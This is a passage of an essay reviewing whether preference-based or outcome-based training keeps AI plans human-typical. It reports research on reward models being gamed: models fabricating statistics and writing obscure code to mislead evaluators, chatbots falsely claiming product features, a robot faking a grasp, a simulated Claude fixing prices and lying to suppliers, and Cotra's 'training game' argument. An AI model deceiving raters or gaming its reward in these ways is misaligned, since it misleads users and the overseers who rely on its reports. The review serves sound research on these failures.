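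This argument largely doesn't apply to preference reward, because Byrnes thinks RLHF mostly doesn't create capabilities. The conventional view is that it makes models nicer and, as a side effect, slightly less able. Unlike the defence about means, this one suggests that preference-trained models stay human-like because the training changes them less, whoever supplies the scores. If developers relied on human approval to teach a model to run a company, the search for a higher score would be just as ruthless. Two of Byrnes's own examples of ruthlessness involve approval. An AI penalised for lying may learn that it's bad to get caught rather than bad to lie, and an AI meant to make a person happy may consider drugging them.

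*Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), also by Byrnes, matches each of four training signals with a typical failure. Imitation can reproduce any human vice. Human approval leads to flattery, for which OpenAI's GPT-4o became notorious. Automatic checks produce a model that satisfies the check by any means, which Byrnes calls a "literal genie". LLM judges produce trickery on tasks where the judge is easy to fool. Byrnes is not a heavy user of these models and relies on other people's reports, so these pairings are best treated as hypotheses. If they hold, automatic checks produce the least human-like failure of the four, since people often flatter and trick each other.

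Combining the rewards may not remove their failures. Byrnes expects a model trained on both automatic checks and LLM judges to guess which it is facing and behave accordingly. For tasks that both score, a reader commenting on the essay predicts instead that training would favour plans that pass the check and look defensible, and that any plans still wrong would be especially hard to catch.

### Selection for rating errors

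Even careful raters make mistakes, and training on their ratings favours the plans that benefit from those mistakes.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 plans for a task. Each plan's rating is its true quality plus the raters' error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The ratings then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the top rating averages $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the ratings, so on average each makes up half of that 4.6. The top rating therefore overstates the plan's quality by about 2.3 on average, even though the raters' errors average zero over all the plans.

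The winning plan is still 2.3 standard deviations better than average, although the best of the thousand is better, at 3.24. Searching more widely also continues to help, in line with Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed, independent errors. With a million plans, the winner's quality and error would each average about 3.4 standard deviations.

The result is much worse if errors are larger or depend on quality. The table gives averages for the top-rated of 1,000 plans, with the standard deviation of true quality fixed at 1.

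| Rating errors | Rating | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1, independent of quality | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Standard deviation 2, independent of quality | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Standard deviation 2, correlation with quality −0.6 | 5.2 | −0.4 | 5.6 |

In the last row, rating errors tend to favor worse plans, perhaps because a confident summary raises the rating of a seriously flawed plan more than that of a sound one. The top-rated plan is then worse than one picked at random. Selecting more strongly for high ratings makes it worse still, because higher ratings now predict lower quality.

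So the dispute depends on what kind of errors raters make. Cotra argues that the errors are systematic and that a capable model would learn to exploit them. Raters reward answers that agree with their false beliefs. They also tend to underrate rare disasters and small harms spread over many people. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training an AI in the 1400s. If the AI worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by hiding the discovery. An outcome reward for predicting the positions of the planets wouldn't create this incentive.

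Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game", which means making one's behaviour look as good as possible to the people who score it, and disregarding what they intended whenever doing so earns more reward. Obvious remedies don't remove the incentive to do this. If a company hires more thoughtful raters or sets traps, the model has an incentive to learn what those raters miss and how to recognise the traps. Even if the company removed every situation in which deception earned more reward, honesty would only earn the same reward as playing the training game.

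That conclusion rests on Cotra's strong assumptions that the model understands its own training about as well as its developers do and that the company takes only basic precautions. Some people have suggested to Cotra that training might favour honesty anyway because it is a simpler strategy, but Cotra isn't convinced.

Christiano worries about the same failure but is less sure that it will happen, and considers it a completely open empirical question whether deceptive models emerge despite simple countermeasures. In this view, the existing arguments make such models plausible but don't justify 90% confidence over 50%. Christiano also expects raters to improve, with AI systems helping them find flaws and with training on deliberately difficult cases. In terms of the table, that would shrink the errors and might also weaken their link with bad plans. Experiments that compare people's ratings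 with the correct answers can test whether raters reward errors in this way.

### Plans that people admire

If the raters make no errors, the plan they pick from 1,000 has a quality of about 3.24, which only about one in 1,700 of the base model's plans reaches. If the base model imitates people well, hardly anyone would have produced that plan. Error-free approval therefore makes the model less human-typical because it selects the best plan, as intended.

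In the flight refund example, many people would phone the airline, wait on hold and accept a voucher. Raters would probably prefer an agent that cites the right clause, attaches the receipts and sets a deadline. They would like to have done this themselves, and a customer willing to settle for a voucher wouldn't need an agent, so their preference isn't a mistake.

In a 2023 exchange about whether RLHF is less safe than imitation, Christiano wrote that he thinks this is probably false for equally useful models, though he is uncertain and suspects the differences are small. Another participant replied in defense of imitation that a base model's outputs are weighted by how likely they are in the real world, so they should resemble things that normally happen as long as nobody steers the model too hard.

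According to the reply, RLHF removes that property. Training a model to be polite makes it predict a world like ours except that everyone is nicer. Real conversations often aren't polite, and politeness is linked to many other things, so changing it may shift the model's other predictions in ways nobody can foresee.

Christiano agreed that models lose variety, and said this was intentional. But he attributed almost all other differences to instruction tuning, and saw no important safety property that is lost when a model predicts human demonstrations instead of internet text. He considered both far safer than asking a base model which action leads to a certain consequence. He did concede one danger specific to ratings: a model may look for any output that people rate highly, including outputs that work by manipulating them.

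The reply's author accepted that the worry also applied to instruction tuning, and was more concerned about RLHF mainly because developers would scale it up. The two sides therefore disagreed less than it first seemed. Korbak and colleagues showed mathematically that RLHF with a KL penalty is a way of conditioning the base model, which narrows the disagreement further. So the strength of the conditioning matters more than the choice between conditioning and training. Asking for the best plan in 1,700 moves a model far from ordinary behaviour with either method.

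### The view that both rewards change little

A third position is that most human-like behaviour comes from pretraining and survives training with either reward. Christiano partly agrees, and has written that people overestimate the practical effect of RLHF compared with the methods developers would otherwise have used. Christiano thinks ChatGPT, for example, would have had much the same impact if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues.

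*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, gives the fullest statement of this view. It proposes that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this account, users are talking to that character, and its personality largely determines what the AI does.

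According to the theory, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would behave that way. This explains some otherwise odd results. When researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is more likely than most people to be malicious. The same training did not have this broad effect when users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, because the model was then just following instructions.

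These results partly support the 2023 reply, since a narrow change spread to unrelated behaviour. But it spread in patterns that people can recognise.

If the theory is right, the kind of character that the rewarded behaviour suggests matters more than whether the reward comes from a person or a program. Outcome training that rewards tampering with tests would make the Assistant more of a cheat, and preference training that rewards flattery would make it a flatterer. Outcome training on tasks with no loopholes might do little harm. Cheats and flatterers are both human types, so the Assistant's plans would still be typical of some kind of person, though perhaps not one the user would want help from.

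Studies of models' internal workings give the theory some support. Marks and colleagues cite work showing that post-trained models reuse most of the internal features they learned in pretraining, and that the features which drive the Assistant's behaviour are also active when the model processes ordinary text about human characters. One study found that under 1% of features were new. The researchers caution that reused features may be easier to find than new ones.

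They are also unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the Assistant explains. In one of their hypothetical cases, developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, and it might learn to try one character after another until one holds the user's attention. Each character would behave like a person, and none would want to keep the user hooked, but the system as a whole would be following a plan that no character has. Someone who read the conversation a few lines at a time would notice nothing unusual.

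More post-training could weaken the theory. Marks and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can teach a system to play chess and Go well without any human examples, so skills don't have to come from human characters. The evidence on language models is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data, while in another, small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that greatly expanded post-training will create more room for behaviour that doesn't come from any persona. Their intuition is that the theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year.

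*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts the theory for current models but argues that it will fail later. A persona can influence a plan at two points, when the model thinks of options and when it chooses among them. Suppose a robot is fetching coffee and a baby is in the way. A friendly character wouldn't think of kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up. Outcome training makes a model better at both steps, but only in the sense of earning more reward. After enough of it, the model will face choices that no character in its training text has faced, and will have to extrapolate. People extend their values to new situations by living and reflecting, and the essay argues that there is no reason to expect training on mathematics and programming problems to produce the same result.

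Commenters on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raised two good objections. One is that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no wise superhuman example to follow, so the comparison with human growth may be unfair. The other is that a model becomes superintelligent gradually, so it doesn't suddenly have to guess how to behave. If developers alternate training for skill with training for character, the motives they have reinforced will probably persist. The commenter who made this second objection worried more that rewarding a model for sounding virtuous could select a character that is only pretending, a problem that comes from raters as much as from outcome rewards.

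According to both the persona theory and Byrnes's argument, today's human-like behaviour comes mainly from imitation, and enough reinforcement learning could override it. They differ on how soon that will happen. On either account, the amount of training could matter more than the choice between raters and checks, so a fair comparison of the two rewards has to use the same amount of training for both.

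### Whether human-typical plans are worth keeping

The best reason to want typical plans is that they stay within limits nobody thought to state. Someone who asks a colleague to recover the cost of a flight doesn't forbid faking a death certificate, because most people would never consider it. A model that plans as they do wouldn't consider it either. Raters can enforce such a limit only after they have seen a model break it.

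Familiar plans are also easier to supervise. If dangerous behaviour comes from traits such as ambition or resentment, as Marks and colleagues expect under their theory, auditors know what to look for and have many human examples to study.

But typical human behaviour includes much that nobody should want from an AI. According to Byrnes, Microsoft trained its 2023 Bing chatbot by imitation alone, with no reinforcement learning. The chatbot acted proud, jealous and spiteful, and it tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. In a simulation described by Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with competitors and lied to suppliers, as human managers have done.

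People also game the systems that judge them. A student who knows an examiner's prejudices, for example, may write an essay to suit them. Cotra's examples are tax avoidance, office politics and p-hacking (trying different analyses of the data until one looks significant), and she expects AI systems to respond to incentives in more human ways as they understand their situation better. Playing the training game may therefore be a typically human plan, in which case keeping a model close to human behaviour wouldn't rule it out.

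Developers could train models to imitate only the best people. In the discussion of *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, a reader proposes narrowing the training data until the failures disappear. Byrnes agrees that imitation has significant safety advantages, but doesn't think it can produce superhuman abilities. He points out that companies turned to other kinds of training because they wanted more capable models.

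The value of human-like plans therefore depends on the task. Byrnes is happy for a ruthless optimiser to play chess or design chips, since a strange move is fine if it is legal and wins. The case for human-like plans is strongest where an agent deals with other people and a check can cover only a small part of what matters, as in the airline example. In a few respects, a typical human would be the wrong model. Marks and colleagues want an AI to be comfortable with being switched off or modified. Few characters in human writing feel that way, so they suggest adding stories about AIs that do to the training data.

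## Experiments that compare human ratings with correctness on the same task

Rating errors are easiest to study on tasks that have a right answer or a score. A researcher can train one model on people's judgments and another on the answer or score, then measure how well each does.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison years before RLHF chatbots existed. Its neural networks controlled eight simulated robots and played seven Atari games. The networks started out acting at random, so training had no human behaviour to preserve, and anything human-like in their later behaviour had to come from the ratings.

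Contractors watched pairs of clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and picked the one they thought was better, usually within five seconds. Some networks trained on a reward model fitted to these choices, while others trained directly on the score programmed into the simulator or game. As a further check, the researchers replaced the contractors with a program that always picked the higher-scoring clip.

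On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the score. Comparisons made by people ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On a robot called Ant, however, people did clearly better than the program, apparently because they had been instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

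The Atari results were more mixed. In most games, training on people's choices worked about as well as training on the program's, or slightly worse. The exception was Enduro, a racing game in which a network exploring at random seldom scores because it seldom passes another car. Contractors rewarded any progress towards passing, and the network trained on their choices beat a standard algorithm trained on the score, although a different algorithm did about as well from the score alone. In Qbert, the network trained on people's choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence. The large differences suggest that human ratings improve training when raters can see progress that isn't reflected in the score, but make it worse when raters can't understand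 the clips.

Ratings also worked for a task that had no existing score. Researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes a backflip trained on a reward formula that took two hours to write as a lot less elegant. The ratings produced a style that people liked, but it is hard to say whether that style was human-like, because the robot has only one leg.

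The same post describes a robot that was meant to grasp an object while raters watched through a camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping, and raters approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. A check that read the object's position from the simulator would have given the trick no reward. Few people asked to pick something up would think of this trick, so the raters approved a plan that was not typical of humans.

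Some odd plans arose without any rater error. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some networks learned to play Pong without losing or scoring points, in rallies that repeated forever. The comparisons in that test came from the program and were always correct about the score. The reward model had learned only from early play and predicted poorly for the kind of play that came later.

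### Stories and programming problems

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for similar tricks in language models, using two tasks whose right answers they could determine without the raters.

In the first task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues narrowed the choices to the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. In the second task, from the APPS dataset, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

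The models were small. Llama-2-7B answered the questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote the programs, each after a round of imitation training on example solutions. Reinforcement learning then used one of three rewards:

- a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions
- a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers
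- for programming, a stand-in for human ratings, since Wen and colleagues had too few real ones to train a reward model

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the questions. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

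| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, stand-in for ratings | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

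Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the increase either. Reduced effort doesn't explain it, because the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model was better at making a wrong answer look right. In one case, it supported its answer to a question about open-access journals with invented statistics on how much open access would add to national economies. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason. The model had also fabricated evidence before reinforcement learning, but less convincingly. That evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes started an argument by defending one answer and finished by defending the other.

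Similarly, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs usually failed the first. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator caught only the mistake in the earlier model's program. That program was divided into clear functions, which made the mistake easy to find. The trained model wrote fewer such functions and used more tangled loops and conditions, so evaluators gave up reading its code and relied on their tests. It also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

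Wen and colleagues tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had previously identified deliberately planted bad behaviour with near-perfect accuracy, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

### The same models trained on correctness

The most direct comparison of the two rewards is in an appendix to the paper. Wen and colleagues trained the same models on the same tasks, but rewarded an answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every test. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

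Correctness went up, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators became somewhat more likely to approve wrong outputs, but the increase was much smaller than after training on the ratings or a proxy for them. This supports the claim that the ratings had led the models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses, and that reinforcement learning alone doesn't do so to the same degree.

The programming result is the more convincing of the two. Evaluators became more confident about these programs, and their confidence better predicted whether a program worked.

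On the questions, the improvement came from arguments that were generally unconvincing, because the reward gave no credit for the argument. Evaluators often answered that they were unsure, which Wen and colleagues counted as not approving. By this measure, a model that argues badly for everything misleads few people, but it also fails to persuade them when it is right. Training on correctness alone therefore has the drawback that the model's explanations do little to help people decide whether to trust its answers.

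### What the models could see

In place of human ratings of programs, Wen and colleagues checked whether a program passed the two simplest official tests, a measure that didn't directly use anyone's preferences. They chose it because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The check approximates a hurried rater's judgment fairly well. Its correlation with evaluators' judgments was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another, and 0.49 between evaluators and the full set of tests.

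Even so, this is an outcome reward with a weak check. The programming experiments compare two tests with about 34, and the failures are the kind of accepted errors that Moya and colleagues analyse. The experiments are good evidence that a weak check, whether by a person or a program, teaches a model to satisfy that check, but much weaker evidence about preference reward, because two tests can't detect anything else a rater might dislike. A person who read the tangled code might well have marked it down, so the drop in readability may come from using a check that ignores readability.

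The question task has a different problem. The appendix's list of training data describes the model's input as a question and two answer options, and doesn't mention the passage. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the model saw only about the first 480 tokens of the passage, about a tenth of an average one, and that the reward models saw none of it.

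Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each passage and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. For 86% to 88% of questions, GPT-4o judged that it didn't. If 88% are unanswerable, a model that gets every other question right and has a 50% chance of guessing these correctly will be right about 56% of the time. Being correct could therefore add little to the reward of the model being trained, and a reward model without access to the story couldn't have distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, so there was almost nothing to learn except persuasion.

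They also noticed that the models they trained with the original code gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The released starting model already answered B to 88.5% of questions before any reinforcement learning.

Next they repaired the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, that can read much longer texts. They also had it reason before answering, and their prompts described an automatic check that marks whether each quotation appears in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup it had stayed around 50%.

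This is a strong result, but it doesn't isolate the cause as cleanly as the critique suggests. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text can't be the whole reason accuracy fell with the original code. Chandna and colleagues count only a fall in accuracy as reward hacking, but a reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance is still roughly what Wen and colleagues reported.

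The repaired experiment also had no human evaluators, so it didn't measure whether people believed the new model's wrong answers, which still made up 28% of the total. A better model could make fewer mistakes but be more persuasive about the ones it makes.

For programming, the critique found that training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Both limits could encourage dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of the effect. The comparison with correctness training is another reason for doubt, because if the same limits applied when the model trained on all the tests, they can't explain why that model misled people less.

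Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They argued that a real rater can't check a long article for every answer, so they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate that limit. They also said that they had neither prompted nor explicitly rewarded deception, and that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. A reader of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice, and that people had cited it as a natural example of a model learning to mislead.

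The reply is reasonable about the raters but not about the model. Hurried raters are common, and the evaluators in this experiment had only three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour at an ordinary pace. But no developer who wants correct answers would hide most of the story from the model answering the questions. The judges in the earlier studies that Wen and colleagues cite also had help that this reward model lacked, such as debates between opposing sides and a tool that verified quotations.

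The measurements of the human evaluators still stand, because the evaluators had the full passage and still approved more wrong answers. The question-answering experiment shows that a model will learn to bluff when it can't find the answer and the rater can't check. It doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has already done so in products trained on user feedback.

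### Ratings given after the consequences

If raters go wrong because they judge too early, one remedy is to show them the outcome first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation") with chatbots that advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses.

In the shopping version, a customer chooses among three products and has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of features that the customer can't. With ordinary preference reward, the customer rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, knowing only what it has said. With hindsight, the customer rates it after a simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement. A chatbot that describes a 4K television as 8K can earn a high rating from the first method but not the second.

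The ratings during training came from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The same model simulated the customer and the outcomes. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the customer's actual benefit fell below zero. Both rose during training on hindsight ratings.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from one of the two chatbots. They measured benefit on a scale where buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

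| Measure | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally until they found out what they had bought. On average, those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing. Their first ratings showed no significant correlation with how well they had done, so a company that collected only those ratings would not have detected the problem.

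A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), looked at what the chatbots trained on immediate ratings had learned. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that disregards whether it is true. The researchers tested one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on cases where the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or was listed without information about it. Before training on ratings, the model claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it didn't and 20.9% of cases where the information was missing. After training, the figures were 67.9% and 84.5%.

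The model may simply have become confused about the products. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked it separate multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to an answer as its belief, $p$. They compared this with its claim to the customer, $y$, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their index of indifference to truth is

$$1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is 0 for a model that always says what it believes, and also for one that always says the opposite, since a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth. It is 1 when claims have nothing to do with beliefs. Training on immediate ratings raised it by 0.285. The model still had much of the information, but what it told customers depended less on it.

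True but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, became 57.8 percentage points more common in the shop. The loss in customer benefit associated with each one also rose, from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after.

The figures for misleading statements are somewhat uncertain because a language model labelled the statements, and people who labelled a sample barely agreed with each other about what counted. The rates of false product claims are more reliable because each claim can be checked against the table. The effect was also much weaker in a broad set of other advice tasks, where each kind of misleading language rose by 8 to 10 points. Because the raters in training were simulated, the experiments can't show how easily real raters would have fallen for the same claims over thousands of conversations, though the results from the 200 shoppers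 suggest that they would have.

Hindsight ratings combine features of both rewards. A rater still decides what is good, and could in principle object to how the chatbot made the sale, but the chatbot can't change the outcome by describing it attractively. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. Hindsight ratings therefore remove the reward for fooling the rater, but a simulator that consistently overrated expensive televisions could presumably still teach a chatbot to recommend them. It is also much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than whether a career plan worked out, and Liang and colleagues expect a simple simulation to be inadequate for long chains of cause and effect.

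### How people would have done the same tasks

None of these experiments measured whether a model's plans were human-typical. They measured scores, correctness, approval and the truth of product claims.

A few results give indirect evidence about how typical of humans an AI's plans are. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained game-playing agents on expert demonstrations as well as preferences. Without access to the game score, the agents beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and outplayed humans in two, so human feedback evidently didn't limit them to human skill. But we can't tell from the scores whether they played the way humans do, only faster or more accurately, or in a different way.

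The deceptive language models may have behaved more like people than it seems. A student who has read one page of a story might well invent a quotation to defend an answer about it, and many salespeople have told a customer that a product has a feature without checking. Training on approval made these models less honest, but it may have replaced one kind of human behaviour with another. The robot hand in front of the camera is a better candidate for a plan that raters approve but people wouldn't make.

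The choice of tasks also favours the outcome reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, notes that automatic checks work only where someone can verify the output objectively, and even there usually capture a narrow idea of quality. A direct comparison needs such a check, so researchers run it on games, quizzes and programming problems. Raters who care about how a model gets its result have little to object to on these tasks. An agent that lies to an airline to get a refund would be a fairer test of what raters can add, but none of these studies trained one.

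For programming, it would have been fairly easy to measure directly how close the code was to what people write. APPS comes with reference solutions, and Wen and colleagues had already trained their starting model to imitate them. They found that incorrect programs became more complex and less modular than the starting model's, which may indicate a move away from human code, but they didn't compare the programs with the human solutions themselves. Measuring the human solutions, the starting model's programs and the trained model's programs in the same way, after training on two tests and after training on all of them, would show which reward moved the code further from what people write.

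## Experiments that add a pull towards human behaviour to an outcome reward

In games, it is easy to measure how closely an AI follows human behaviour. Online servers record millions of moves, so researchers can give a program positions from real games and count how often it picks the person's move. Winning is also a simple outcome reward. Researchers can therefore compare programs that pursue only wins with programs that also have a pull towards human play.

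### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added search to neural networks that only imitate people. In search, the program tries out continuations and estimates which lead to a win. For chess, the imitators were Maia, a set of networks that other researchers had trained on roughly 10 million online games at each of several skill levels. The search in effect maximised the expected result minus a KL penalty for departing from the imitator's move probabilities. One setting controlled how closely the penalty kept the program to moves people usually play.

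Search with a moderate pull towards imitation made the program more human-like. The Maia chess network for players rated 1900 predicted 53.2% of those players' moves on its own, 54.3% with search and a moderate pull, and 52.4% with search and the weakest pull tested. For professional Go games, the corresponding figures were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%. Some settings predicted human moves better than the imitation network alone and also beat it in more than 90% of games.

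This is probably because strong players look ahead. An imitator learns their moves without the calculation behind them, and the 1900 network plays hundreds of rating points below the people it copies. Search supplies some of the missing calculation. So a pure imitator isn't necessarily the most human-like program. A modest push towards winning can make it play more like skilled people, while a stronger push makes it play less like them.

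Diplomacy is a harder test because it depends on cooperation. Seven players fight over a map of Europe, and in the version researchers use they can't talk, so they have to propose alliances through their moves. Jacob and colleagues tested two existing agents that had learned by playing against copies of themselves. The one that started from scratch predicted 29.1% of human orders, and the one that started from an imitation of human games still predicted only 37.8%. Search with a strong pull towards human play predicted people about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. Search with a weaker pull scored higher and predicted people better than search with no pull.

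The second self-play agent is the closest of these to a language model in outcome training, since both start by imitating humans. Its result suggests that starting this way isn't enough to keep behaviour human-like once training rewards only outcomes.

### Results with human partners

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the pull into training as well as search. They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one AI agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The table ranks the four agents by Elo, a rating based on results, among the 43 participants who played at least five games. An equal share of the score among seven players would be about 14%.

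| Agent | Training | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 1 | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot | Winning against a fixed imitation of people | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 32 | 13% |

The standard errors are three to four points, so the tournament can't clearly separate BRBot from the two Diplodocus agents. The gap between these three and DORA is much larger. DORA plays very well against copies of itself, but it plans as if other players will behave like those copies. One of three experts who reviewed anonymised games remarked that it didn't seem to allow for human vindictiveness. In one game it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. All three experts named a Diplodocus agent as the most human-like.

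BRBot had a different problem. It offered cooperation to everyone at once, sometimes through orders that an expert called ridiculous. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how such behaviour can arise. An agent that trains against an imitation of people may discover odd actions that happen to make the imitation play slightly better but confuse real people. A language model can exploit a reward model in much the same way.

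Hu and colleagues worked on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents trained by self-play can average 24.61 points out of 25 (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*), but they develop private conventions that fail with new partners. Hu and colleagues trained an agent with a pull towards human play, and it did better than human experts when paired with strangers of varied skill. With expert partners, it also did better than an agent trained only to respond well to an imitation of people. Dizdarević and colleagues later used a similar method to build artificial partners to replace people in tests, because agents trained by imitation alone handle unfamiliar situations badly.

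In Diplomacy and Hanabi, familiar behaviour helps an agent win because the other players are people. An agent trained by self-play doesn't learn this because its training partners aren't people. An outcome reward from games with real people would presumably favour human conventions without an added penalty for departing from them. But a model that fixes a program to pass a set of tests has no partner, and passing the tests doesn't depend on working in a familiar way.

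Calling the Diplodocus agents human-like is also somewhat misleading, because after the first turn they chose their own moves with only a very weak pull towards human play. They assumed that other players would stay fairly close to human play. One expert noticed that the agents made moves that were stronger than a person's and that you wouldn't expect from a person. Part of the agents' success came from predicting how people would play, which doesn't require playing like them.

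### Rewarding work that could pass for a person's

Damani and colleagues tested a more direct pull on language models. They trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the model's outputs from a set of demonstrations, which people had written in two of the three tasks. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, the reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}] \times D(\phi(y), x)$$

The first factor is an ordinary outcome reward. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration, and $\phi$ selects which features of the output the discriminator receives. Only correct answers get a reward, and the reward is larger if the answer looks human.

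The discriminator goes on learning as the model changes. If a feature appears in a share $\rho$ of the demonstrations and a share $\pi$ of the model's outputs, an ideal discriminator gives it the value

$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone and the model's share has risen to 50%. An ominous story then gets a reward of $0.1/(0.1+0.5) = 0.17$, while any other story gets $0.9/(0.9+0.5) = 0.64$. The model loses reward for overusing the tone, even if nobody has noticed the overuse or written a rule against it.

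The ideal reward, averaged over many outputs, is the pass rate multiplied by a resemblance score. That score peaks at 0.5 when the model produces every feature as often as the demonstrations do. The reward therefore favours the whole range of human work, not just a single top-rated output.

### Bug fixes

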